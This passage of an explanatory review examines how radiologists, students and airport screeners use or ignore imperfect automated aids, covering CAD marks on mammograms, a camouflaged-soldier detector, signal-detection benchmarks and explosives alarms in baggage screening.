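|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |
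| All healthy cases | 90% | 86% |

Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where they were. Six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. With these excluded, readers recalled 33% of the cancers with no marks when using the software's output and 54% without it, so invisible cancers cannot explain the gap.

Differences between the two groups of readers might explain part of the loss. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped, although that difference could be due to chance. They were more reluctant to recall patients, with a criterion, calculated from the averages, of about 0.6 compared with 0.3 for readers without the software. Their d′ was about 1.3, compared with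 1.5. A group that was already unusually reluctant to recall patients would produce a similar shift. But the loss was largest on cancer cases with no marks at all, as automation bias would predict.

Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations for the omission errors. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, which would produce mainly search errors. Or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, which would produce mainly decision errors. Readers were instructed to study the films before looking at the software's output, but they recorded their findings on the same printout that showed the marks. Without eye tracking, nobody can say how much each explanation contributed.

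The earlier trial offers some support for the idea that the software can reassure readers. Readers who were unsure about a healthy case without the software tended to move towards the correct answer, "no recall", when they saw it with the software. The same tendency would move them towards the wrong answer when the software had missed a cancer. It could also help explain why the software made no difference on average in the trial, since helpful and harmful effects can cancel out.

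The habit was reasonable given what the readers had seen before. In each set of 60 cases in the trial, only one or two of the cases without marks had contained a cancer, and 6 to 11 had been healthy. In the new set, 9 of the 27 cases without marks contained a cancer. Nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

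### What happened in American clinics

US regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Some early results were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, another review, describes a clinical study by Freer and Ulissey in which CAD helped radiologists find 19.5% more cancers and raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. They rejected 97.4% of the marks, almost all of which were false.

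Larger studies of everyday practice were less favourable. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on more than 429,000 mammograms from clinics before and after they introduced CAD. Specificity fell, and Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* reports a 20% increase in biopsies. The same group then analysed over 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 facilities. With CAD, specificity and positive predictive value were lower, while sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*). Radiology Today notes that cancers found with CAD were also no smaller or less advanced.

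These studies compared clinics as they happened to use the software, so other differences between the clinics may have affected the results. They also did not record which marks radiologists dismissed. The fall in specificity suggests radiologists followed some false marks, and the Chicago study suggests they would also have ignored many correct ones.

A rough calculation suggests that marks would help a radiologist find few additional cancers in ordinary screening. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer and she finds 4 of the 5 unaided. In the Chicago study, the marks helped radiologists find about 12% of the cancers they had overlooked. At that rate, she would find one additional cancer for every 8,000 or so women screened, and would see about 16,000 false marks. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year, it would take her more than a year and a half to find that one additional cancer.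 Health Imaging quotes a similar estimate by Nishikawa's group, that it may take several thousand mammograms before a radiologist finds CAD useful.

A radiologist would also rarely learn that a mark she had dismissed was correct, since the cancer might come to light only years later. Radiology Today reports that Nishikawa therefore suggested clinics review all their missed cancers each year. He was almost certain they would find some that the software had marked. Radiologists would then see their own mistakes with the software.

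### Marks on request

Another approach is to hide the marks until the radiologist asks about a particular place. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues compared this with ordinary automatic marks in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. When a reader queried a spot that the software had also marked, the mark appeared with a suspicion score. Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013) reports that readers detected cancerous masses better with this system than with automatic marks. The researchers concluded that it might allow earlier detection without more false recalls.

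This seems to conflict with Kunar's experiment, in which students missed more cancers when the marks were optional. But her students could request the marks only for a whole image, and often did not. The readers in the Dutch study asked about places they had already noticed, so they did not have to work through false marks everywhere else. The software helped them judge those places, which is useful if radiologists see and dismiss many of the cancers they miss.

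The score may have contributed as much as hiding the marks until the radiologist requested them. Ordinary marks came without a score, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Marks on request are also unlikely to help with search errors, because a radiologist has no reason to query a place she has never noticed.

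## Camouflaged soldiers: trust after seeing an aid make mistakes

Most CAD marks on mammograms are false, so it is hard to tell whether radiologists expect too little of them. Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma and her colleagues studied how people react to an aid that makes fewer mistakes than they do, so that refusing its help makes them less accurate.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students, and an earlier army report by Dzindolet and colleagues gives many of the details. The students saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for three quarters of a second each. About half of the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier, so students had no reason to favour answering "absent" on the basis of how often soldiers appeared. Some soldiers were easy to spot and others were well hidden.

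The experimenters said that a computer routine, the "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. Its answer appeared as the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one. The detector could influence students' decisions, but the circle did not mark where in the photograph to look.

Before starting, students learned that their aid was not perfect and guessed how many mistakes it would make on 200 photographs. The average guess was 14, so they expected it to be right 93% of the time. Other students, who expected advice from a previous participant instead of a machine, guessed 46 mistakes, or 77% correct.

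### Refusing a better aid

For the main test, students judged each photograph and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. After the last photograph, some learned how many mistakes they and the detector had made. The students could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen photographs, but had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Among those who had learned that the detector had far outperformed them, 81% chose their own answers.

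The army report also describes an experiment by Moes and colleagues in which 67% of students refused an aid that had made half as many mistakes as they had over 200 trials. Refusing cost little in tasks like these. A student who had made 40 mistakes in 200 trials could expect to get eight out of ten answers right herself, and nine with an aid that was twice as good, so she would lose 50 cents in coupons by refusing it.

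Students also explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. Among students who had made about as many mistakes as the detector, 71% correctly pointed out that switching would not earn them more. Others thought it unfair to profit from answers that were not their own. One wanted the reward to depend "on how well I did or didn't do". Nine of 54 students with the detector gave this kind of reason, compared with 24 of 55 students whose aid was another person.

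People may therefore refuse an aid for reasons other than distrust. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, point out that people may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge how good the options are, or may knowingly take the worse one. Competition with the machine could be one reason for this last behaviour. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call this a John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. They expected it to be stronger when people were more personally invested in doing the task unaided.

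In another experiment from the army report, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The detector was wrong on 40%, 25% or 10% of the photographs, depending on the group. Students had an estimated 27% chance of making an error when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, and the detector's overall accuracy did not change this pattern. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that students relied on the detector too much when its advice came first and too little when it came afterwards.

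The figures of 27% and 13% do not show that the students relied too much on the detector. A student who copied every answer would be wrong whenever the detector was wrong and never when it was right. Ignoring the detector would make a student wrong about equally often in both cases, provided that the student's mistakes fell on photographs of average difficulty. The students' results are much closer to what ignoring the detector would produce than to what copying it would. The two experiments also measured different things, since participants in one gave an answer for each photograph, while those in the other made a single choice between all of the detector's answers and none of them.

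### Why a few mistakes cost so much trust

In the 2002 experiments, students rated automated aids above human ones but were more likely to refuse an automated aid. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this by proposing that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever go wrong. A machine's mistake violates this expectation, so it stands out more than a person's would, and trust falls below the level that the machine's whole record would justify. Students expected a detector to make 14 mistakes in 200 and a fellow student to make 46, so 20 mistakes would be disappointing from the detector but much better than expected from the student.

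This cannot explain all of the refusals, because students also tended to prefer their own answers when the alternative came from a person. The schema is needed mainly to explain why students rejected machines more often than people despite expecting more of machines. A feeling that they ought to rely on themselves would not explain that difference, since students mentioned it more often when their aid was human.

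Students may have trusted the detector even less because they would notice and remember its obvious mistakes without learning of its most useful successes. A student who has clearly seen a soldier knows that "absent" is wrong. But when the detector finds a soldier she has missed, she cannot tell this from a false alarm unless someone gives her the answer. The army report mentions a later experiment in which feedback about the detector's better performance, after each photograph or at the end, reduced refusals. Feedback did not eliminate them, since the 81% had also seen the scores.

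*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found that an aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did. The 75 participants studied a series of images and then had to pick them out from distractors on 40 trials. On each trial they gave an answer, received the aid's recommendation and answered again. They rated their trust in the aid as they went along.

It can be rational to react more strongly to an aid's failures than to its successes. Suppose a woman trusts an aid as much as if she had seen it get 13 of 14 answers right, so she expects it to be right 92.9% of the time. Another correct answer raises her estimate to 14 in 15, or 93.3%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 13 in 15, or 86.7%. The failure changes her estimate 13 times as much as the success, even though she gives every answer equal weight. To show that trust has fallen too far, researchers have to compare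 it with the aid's whole record. The coupon choice allows that comparison because students had the totals in front of them.

Losing trust in an aid also does not always change what people do. The army report describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each part of the plant by hand or leave it to the automation, and one part failed from time to time. People rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after failures. Their use of the automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves. On this view, a student who loses some trust in the detector should still use it as long as she thinks it is better than she is.

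### Explaining the mistakes

If mistakes damage trust because they are surprising, explaining why they happen should reduce the damage. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this in three more studies with the Fort Sill photographs. Students initially considered the detector trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. For example, a detector that looks for contrasts might mistake the shadow of a tree for a person. Students who knew why the detector might err trusted and relied on it more.

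The explanation also increased trust when the detector was not accurate enough to justify it. Knowing why a detector makes mistakes does not show how often it makes them. The same explanation about shadows could apply to a detector that errs on 10 of 200 photographs or one that errs on 80. The students' trust had recovered, but it was no better matched to the detector's accuracy.

An explanation could still make people's reliance more accurate if it helped them recognise the risky cases. Someone who knows that shadows trigger false alerts can doubt the detector in woodland and trust it on open ground. But looking at the scene takes time, and these students had less than a second. They were also new to the detector, whereas the professionals whose trust researchers have measured with questionnaires, such as airport screeners, use their aids every day.

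### Cues that draw attention away from other targets

In another study, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets in the terrain below. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped participants find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected targets of higher priority, which had no cue.

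Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable, so the participants took account of how good the cues were. But they also relied more on reliable cues when the terrain looked more realistic, even though a realistic picture does not make a cue more accurate.

These cues directed attention to something in the scene, which the contrast detector's output could not do. That may be why the cues narrowed the search while students refused the detector. People can also look at a cue they distrust, as they did with the unreliable circles in the letter search by Moher and colleagues.

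It is less clear whether participants failed to look at the unexpected targets or looked without noticing them. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that when the cues were only partly reliable, participants found more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object. If those targets were close to the cued object, participants may have looked near even the ones they missed. Those misses would then be recognition errors, but detection rates cannot confirm this.

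Similar problems occur with newer equipment. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested imperfect cues that an augmented-reality headset overlaid on the wearer's view. As the title indicates, the cues supported visual search well but sometimes influenced people too strongly.

### The best that two judges could do

In the coupon choice, students had to take all of the detector's answers or none. In most real work, people can combine an aid's advice with their own judgement on every image. Researchers measure how well people do this by comparing their performance with the best mathematically possible.

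Suppose that a person and an aid each gather evidence about the same image, and that the random errors in their evidence are independent. Each judge's evidence is measured in units of its own standard deviation. A target then raises the person's evidence by d′₁ on average and the aid's by d′₂. If someone adds the two together with weights a₁ and a₂, a target raises the total by a₁d′₁ + a₂d′₂. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the total is √(a₁² + a₂²). Dividing one by the other gives the d′ of the joint judgement:

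d′ = (a₁d′₁ + a₂d′₂) / √(a₁² + a₂²)

This is largest when each judge's weight is proportional to that judge's own d′. Setting a₁ = d′₁ and a₂ = d′₂ gives:

ideal d′ = (d′₁² + d′₂²) / √(d′₁² + d′₂²) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

If a graph plots the person's evidence on the horizontal axis and the aid's on the vertical axis, images with a target form one round cloud of points and images without a target form another. The centres of the clouds are d′₁ apart horizontally and d′₂ apart vertically. The ideal d′ is the straight-line distance between the centres, given by Pythagoras' theorem.

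Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with this ideal in three experiments with a total of 113 participants. Each image was a square of random dots, and participants decided whether it was mostly blue or mostly orange, so they did not have to search for anything. Participants knew that the aid, which had a d′ of 3, was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was.

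In the first experiment, people without the aid called 82% of the orange images and 14% of the blue ones orange. That is a d′ of about 2. Combining it ideally with the aid's d′ of 3 would give √(2² + 3²) = √13, or about 3.6. With the aid, the two rates were 90% and 10%, a d′ of only about 2.6. The table converts these values into mistakes, assuming that the aid and the ideal judge favour neither colour.

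| Who decides | d′ | Mistakes in 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.0 | 16 |
| Person with the aid | 2.6 | 10 |
| Aid alone | 3.0 | 7 |
| Ideal combination | 3.6 | 4 |

The aid helped, but on average participants would have done better by copying all of its answers. Across the three experiments, their d′ was about 1.0 below the ideal. Earning and losing points in the third experiment made no clear difference.

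Difficulty in choosing the right weights can hardly be the reason, because people would have reached a d′ of (2 + 3)/√2, or about 3.5, by giving their own evidence and the aid's equal weight. They seem to have ignored the numbers for the strength of the evidence, since they did just as well in the experiment where the aid named only a colour. Such yes-or-no advice lowers the best possible d′. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar, √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3d′₁d′₂), which assumes that the aid's threshold is set to suit the person using it. For this example it comes to about 3.3, still well above what people achieved.

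Bartlett and McCarley also estimated how far the aid's answer moved participants' criterion. The criterion should have moved by about 1.2 towards the colour the aid named, but it moved only about half as far. This comes close to measuring discounting directly, because participants knew how accurate the aid was and still gave its answers too little weight.

The ideal would be lower if the person and the aid found the same images difficult. In these experiments, a computer drew the aid's evidence separately for each image, which guaranteed independent errors. But radiologists and CAD software tend to detect the same cancers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best possible d′ in the example would fall from 3.6 to about 3.1, hardly better than the aid alone. Applying the simple formula to mammograms would therefore exaggerate how far radiologists fall short of the ideal.

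Later studies found larger losses when good advice could have helped more. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, tested 127 people with aids of different accuracy on easier and harder tasks. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. This pattern would arise if people always gave an aid a little weight, which is about right for a poor aid but far too little for an excellent one.

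People also did worse when they had to search. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) reports that performance was far below the ideal and lower than in the earlier abstract tasks. According to McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do. That agrees with the finding that students refused the detector more often than a human aid.

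### What the shortfall does not explain

The benchmark accounts for how good the person and the aid are on their own, so a shortfall measures the accuracy lost when the two work together and cannot be blamed simply on a poor aid or a difficult image. The person may be relying on the aid too much rather than too little. Someone who copies every answer in the example gets a d′ of 3.0, which is also below the ideal, because she adds nothing of her own. The calculation also assumes that people look as carefully with the aid as without it. If they search less because help is available, they contribute less, and the shortfall grows even if they give the aid's advice exactly the right weight.

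Even when people use too little of the advice, the shortfall does not show why. Suppose one participant copies the aid on two thirds of the images and fails to read its advice on the rest, where she makes mistakes at her usual rate. Another reads all the advice but forgets it before answering on a third of the images. Someone else remembers all of it but disbelieves it on a random third. Each would make about 10 mistakes in 100 images, as the participants in the first experiment did.

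In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the advice was on the screen for a second before the image appeared, so participants probably saw it. They may not have kept it in mind, and the researchers suspect that people ignored the numbers to save the effort of reading and remembering them. It seems less likely that participants disbelieved the aid entirely, because they knew its accuracy and learned after every image whether their own answer was right.

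Looking at which images people overrule the aid on could narrow down the explanations. If people weigh the advice against what they see, they should overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas the difficulty of the image should matter less if they missed or forgot the advice. Bartlett and McCarley tried to distinguish people who always give the advice too little weight from people who defer completely on some images and not at all on others. Both descriptions fitted the data about equally well. The researchers thought the first was more plausible and suggested comparing easy and difficult images to decide between them. Asking participants to repeat the aid's answer after each image would test more directly whether they had read and remembered it.

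## Airport screeners and explosives alarms: what is ignored and what is missed

Airport screeners search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and explosives. Because they do this for a living, they might use an aid better than volunteers judging coloured dots. At some airports, software draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. Huegli and colleagues tested how screeners respond to these alarms on an easier and a harder set of images, the kind of comparison Bartlett and McCarley had recommended.

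The experiment tested 100 screeners from an international airport, and the analysis covered 98 of them. Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained an explosive, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. One group judged the easier images without an aid, another judged them with the aid, and a third judged the harder images with the aid. To simulate the aid, experts placed frames by hand on 12 of the 16 explosives (75%) and on 34 of the 368 images without an explosive (9%). The screeners knew these rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback.

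### Ignored alarms and missed explosives

Screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms, and they missed most of the explosives that had no alarm.

| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms ignored | 42% | 54% |
| Explosives without an alarm missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |

Three quarters of the explosives had an alarm, so the share of all explosives that screeners found was:

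easier images: 0.75 × 58% + 0.25 × 40% ≈ 54%

harder images: 0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 18% ≈ 39%

A screener who reported every framed image and nothing else would have found 75% of the explosives. On the easier images, screeners still found more explosives with the aid than without it. Nobody saw the harder images without an aid, so it is unknown whether the aid helped there.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the explosives the aid did not frame because they relied on it too much. The evidence is weak, at least for the easier images. If screeners had relied on the absence of a frame, they should have become less willing to report anything in unframed images. Instead, the aid nearly doubled screeners' overall false alarm rate, to about 9%, and most of these false alarms were on unframed images. Screeners with the aid also took as long to clear harmless images as those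 without it, so they don't seem to have searched less.

On the harder images, screeners raised false alarms on only 3% of the harmless images without a frame. That would fit overreliance, but it could also mean they were cautious about reporting explosives in such images with or without an aid. Each set had only four unframed explosives, and these may have been hard to recognise.

### How often an alarm is right

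With 12 true and 34 false alarms, the aid's positive predictive value (PPV) was 12/46, or 26%. Huegli and colleagues give its accuracy as 90% in one place and 83% in another. The counts support 90%, because the aid was correct on 12 explosives and 334 other images out of 384. The lower figure is the average of the aid's 75% hit rate and 91% specificity. Neither figure is much use to a screener deciding about an alarm. An aid that never raised an alarm would have been correct on 96% of these images.

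PPV depends on how common explosives are. If H is the share of explosives that set off an alarm, F the share of other bags that do, and p the prevalence, Bayes' rule gives:

PPV = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

The table applies this to the same aid at three levels of prevalence.

| Bags with an explosive | PPV | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in 384, as in the experiment | 26% | 3 |
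| 1 in 100 | 8% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 123,000 |

According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security, 1–2% of the images that screeners see at work contain an explosive. Nearly all of these explosives are simulated, either by software that inserts pictures of them into images of real bags or by inspectors carrying out covert tests. Real bombs are far rarer. At an illustrative rate of one bomb per million bags, an aid that detected every bomb and raised a false alarm on only 1% of bags would still produce 10,000 false alarms for each true one, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, would be tiny.

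### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

A low PPV alone does not justify ignoring an alarm. The decision also depends on what the screener sees and on how bad each kind of error would be. If P is the chance that the bag contains an explosive, given both the alarm and what she sees, she should send it for a search when:

P × cost of a missed explosive > (1 − P) × cost of a needless search

If the two errors were equally bad, she should search only when P is above 50%. An alarm with a PPV of 26% would not be enough unless something in the image made an explosive about three times as likely. If missing an explosive were a thousand times worse, she should search whenever P is above about 0.1%. She should then search after every alarm in the experiment unless she could almost completely rule out an explosive. She should search even when there was no alarm, since 4 of the 338 images without one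 (1.2%) contained an explosive.

The screeners' judgement was informative but far from conclusive. On the easier images, the average screener cleared about 35 alarms, 5 of them on explosives. On the harder images, the average screener cleared about 38, 6 or 7 of them on explosives. So roughly one in six or seven of the cleared alarms had correctly flagged an explosive. Clearing them would have been sensible only if a needless search were at least a sixth as bad as a missed bomb, which is hard to defend.

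If one bag in a million contained a bomb, then with the same aid and the same quality of judgement, about one in 255,000 of the alarms that screeners cleared would be for a real bomb. Searching all 255,000 bags at five minutes each would take about 21,000 hours. A government might well consider that worthwhile to stop one bomb, but a screener who clears such a bag is not obviously careless. Screeners in the experiment may have been following habits that make sense at work, where explosives are thousands of times rarer.

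The alarms in the experiment also carried less information than the aid's 90% accuracy suggests. All 34 false alarms were on 48 harmless images that closely resembled the images with targets. The aid therefore raised an alarm on 71% of these lookalikes and on 75% of the images with explosives. Among the 64 images in these two groups, the chance of an explosive was 26% with an alarm and 22% without one. The aid's overall accuracy was high mainly because it raised no alarms on the other harmless images.

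This makes the screeners' performance look less poor beside the aid's 75%. They accepted 58% of the true alarms on the easier images but only 13% of the false ones, so they were much better than the aid at telling explosives from lookalikes. Someone who copied the aid would have found more explosives but would also have sent most of the lookalikes for a search.

### The cry-wolf effect

One possible cause of discounting is the cry-wolf effect, in which people fail to respond to alarms after experiencing many false ones. Huegli and colleagues trace the term to a 1983 book by Breznitz.

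Huegli and colleagues also apply the term to any case in which people with an aid detect fewer targets than the aid does alone. This assumes that screeners dismiss correct alarms because earlier false alarms have taught them to expect another. But compliance could also be low because screeners study the framed object, find nothing that looks like an explosive and clear the bag, as they would have done if the aid had never been wrong.

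Researchers can only show that false alarms are responsible by varying them. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that did this with 122 airport screeners and three simulated aids.

| Explosives with an alarm | False alarm rate | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
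| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Two of the aids had a PPV of 30%, but one raised false alarms four times as often as the other. Screeners complied with both about equally, so they seem to have responded to the proportion of alarms that were false rather than to how often false alarms occurred.

CASRA points out that compliance was close to PPV for all three aids. This could be probability matching, in which people follow about the same proportion of alarms as are correct. But someone who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one would produce the same match. The screeners did not distinguish true alarms from false ones perfectly, but they accepted true alarms more often, so they were not ignoring alarms at random.

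Compliance also rises with a better aid partly because more of its alarms mark real explosives, which screeners are more likely to report even without an alarm. Suppose a screener ignores the frames and reports 70% of framed explosives and 10% of framed harmless bags. With a PPV of 30%, she complies with 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28% of alarms. With a PPV of 50%, she complies with 40%. The real screeners complied with 48%, so the better aid may have made them more willing to accept an alarm, but probably by less than the rise from 28% to 48% suggests.

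The strongest evidence that inability matters is the comparison of easy and difficult explosives in the same experiment. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the easier explosives, whichever aid they had. With the aid that raised the most false alarms, they ignored about half of the true alarms on the harder ones. That aid had the same record for both kinds of explosive, so its false alarms cannot explain the difference. False alarms also cannot explain why screeners in the 2022 experiment ignored more true alarms on the harder images, since the easier and harder sets had the same number of false alarms.

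Inability is also an incomplete explanation, because a screener who knows that she cannot judge an object could still send the bag for a search because of the alarm. Whether she does should depend on how reliable she thinks the alarm is. Both explanations therefore probably contribute. The aid's record hardly matters when the explosive is clear enough for her to recognise, but otherwise she has to rely on the alarm, and most of the alarms she has seen were false.

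In a rough signal detection analysis of the 2022 results, screeners had a d′ of about 1.3 on images with an alarm in both sets, but their criterion rose from about 0.5 on the easier images to 0.75 on the harder ones. Taken at face value, this means they could tell true alarms from false ones equally well in both sets but demanded more evidence on the harder images. However, this interpretation depends on a small difference in how many false alarms they accepted, 13% on the easier images and 8% on the harder ones, which could be due to chance. If the true figure were 10% in both sets, d′ would fall from about 1.5 on the easier images to 1.2 on the harder ones, and a weaker ability to tell true alarms from false ones would explain the drop in compliance.

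Huegli and colleagues collected confidence ratings, which could help separate caution from inability, but did not analyse them for the 2022 study. A further experiment could show the same images, with and without frames, to screeners who are used to different false alarm rates. This would separate screeners' unaided ability to recognise explosives from the effect of the aid's false alarm rate on their decisions.

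### Alarms in the wrong place

An explosives alarm can be false even when the bag contains something dangerous, because it may frame a harmless object while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners on such misplaced alarms and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 images, of which 64 contained an explosive, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, and had to click on any item they reported.

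The aid correctly framed 48 of the explosives and raised 32 false alarms. For one group, all 32 false alarms were on harmless bags. For another, all 32 were on images with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. A third group had 16 of each kind.

Screeners missed more knives in both groups with misplaced alarms, by about 8 percentage points. Guns were easier to find, and the group whose false alarms were all misplaced did not miss significantly more of them. The researchers suggest that a misplaced alarm may make screeners stop searching, much as marks did in the letter experiments. But response times, which did not differ between the groups, do not support this idea. The researchers recommend testing it with eye tracking.

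Simple distraction also does not explain the results well. One group saw misplaced alarms on 16 of the 32 knife images and the other on 8. If each alarm harmed only the search of its own image, the alarms should have caused about half as many missed knives in the second group, but it did about as badly. The researchers suspect that a mixture of errors is harder to adapt to. When every false alarm is on an image with a gun or knife, a screener can learn to keep looking after ruling out an explosive. The groups may also have differed in skill, and no group worked without an aid.

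The results for explosives are more encouraging, as screeners found 90–93% of them, compared with the aid's 75%. Even if screeners accepted all 48 correct alarms, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 explosives the aid missed. These were types of explosive that trained screeners recognise well. Working with an imperfect aid therefore does not always make screeners ignore its alarms or miss what it misses. The aid's PPV was also higher than in 2022, at 60% (48 of 80 alarms were correct), so part of the improvement may come from better alarms as well as clearer targets.

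### What screeners say they trust

In the 2022 experiment, screeners' trust in the aid did not significantly predict their compliance or reliance. Trust scores came from 59 screeners who had used the aid and rated twelve statements about it, such as "The system is reliable". If low trust causes screeners to ignore alarms, those who trust the aid least should comply least. But the correlation between trust and compliance was −0.11, so screeners who trusted the aid more were, if anything, slightly less likely to follow its alarms. The correlation between trust and reliance was 0.14.

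With 59 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship, though a strong one is unlikely. The relationship may be weak or absent partly because the questionnaire asks about the aid as a whole. A screener can reasonably believe both that images without an alarm are nearly always safe and that most alarms are false, so it is unclear what single score she should give. Her score is also a poor measure of whether she can recognise the object inside the frame.

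In the 2025 experiment, screeners' average trust was only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of where the false alarms fell. They still found more than 90% of the explosives.

Telling screeners more about the software may not help them judge its alarms. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about an AI system that detects prohibited items. Those with detailed information did better on a factual test. To test their mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system behaves, the researchers also asked the screeners to explain correct and incorrect suggestions from the AI on X-ray images. The detailed information did not improve these explanations.

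The details about the AI also did not increase screeners' trust in it, whereas the explanation of the contrast detector that Dzindolet and colleagues gave students did increase trust. Among screeners who received the details, those who liked working with technology trusted the AI more. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, knowing facts about a system is different from being able to predict its errors, and the researchers suggest discussing examples or practising with the AI instead.

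### Searching every alarmed bag

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second stage, where staff test it for traces of explosives or open it, instead of leaving the decision to the screener at the X-ray monitor. The screener would still check the image for anything the aid had missed. Hügli and colleagues had already advised giving screeners clear instructions whenever an aid's PPV is below 50%, meaning that most of its alarms are false. Real bombs are so rare that this is the case at every airport.

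The table uses the 2022 results to estimate what such a rule could achieve, assuming that a search always finds the explosive and that screeners would treat images without an alarm as they did in the experiment.

| Arrangement | Explosives found, easier images | Explosives found, harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Screener views every image and may clear alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Staff search every alarmed bag; nobody views the other images | 75% | 75% |
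| Staff search every alarmed bag; screener views the other images | 85% | 80% |

For each set of 384 images, the last arrangement would find 5 or 6 more explosives than the screeners did, but would require about 30 more searches of bags without explosives. Searching bags that trigger an alarm would also limit the harm from misplaced alarms, because someone who opens a bag to check a harmless object may find the knife.

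Queues are the main obstacle to searching more bags. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags but cites simulations in which airports could search about 5% without extra staff. The aid in the 2022 experiment raised false alarms on 9% of images. Newer baggage scanners use CT, and CASRA reported that airports and manufacturers expected the false alarm rates of these scanners to fall below 5%.

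A physical search adds new evidence, whereas a longer look at the same X-ray may not. But searchers would also encounter almost only false alarms, and might become careless too. A chemical test for traces of explosives is less vulnerable to such carelessness, because its result depends less on what the person expects to find.

In 2021, according to CASRA, most countries already sent bags that triggered an alarm straight to a manual search, while some let screeners clear alarms on the monitor. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires airports to check a bag again by another method after an explosives alarm. However, screeners may still clear alarms from equipment installed before July 2023 and used without software that detects other prohibited items, unless they cannot tell what the object is.

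### Software that also marks knives and guns

The aids in these experiments raised alarms only for explosives. Newer AI software also marks knives, guns and other prohibited items, and European airports began using it on a larger scale in 2026. Passenger Terminal Today reports that Fraport, the operator of Frankfurt Airport, announced the software's introduction on 22 January. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* states that the rollout covers more than 50 CT scanners across all of the airport's terminals and that security staff make the final decisions.

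Few such products have passed the common European tests. The July list from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) contains software from only two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. Their first entries date from January and April.

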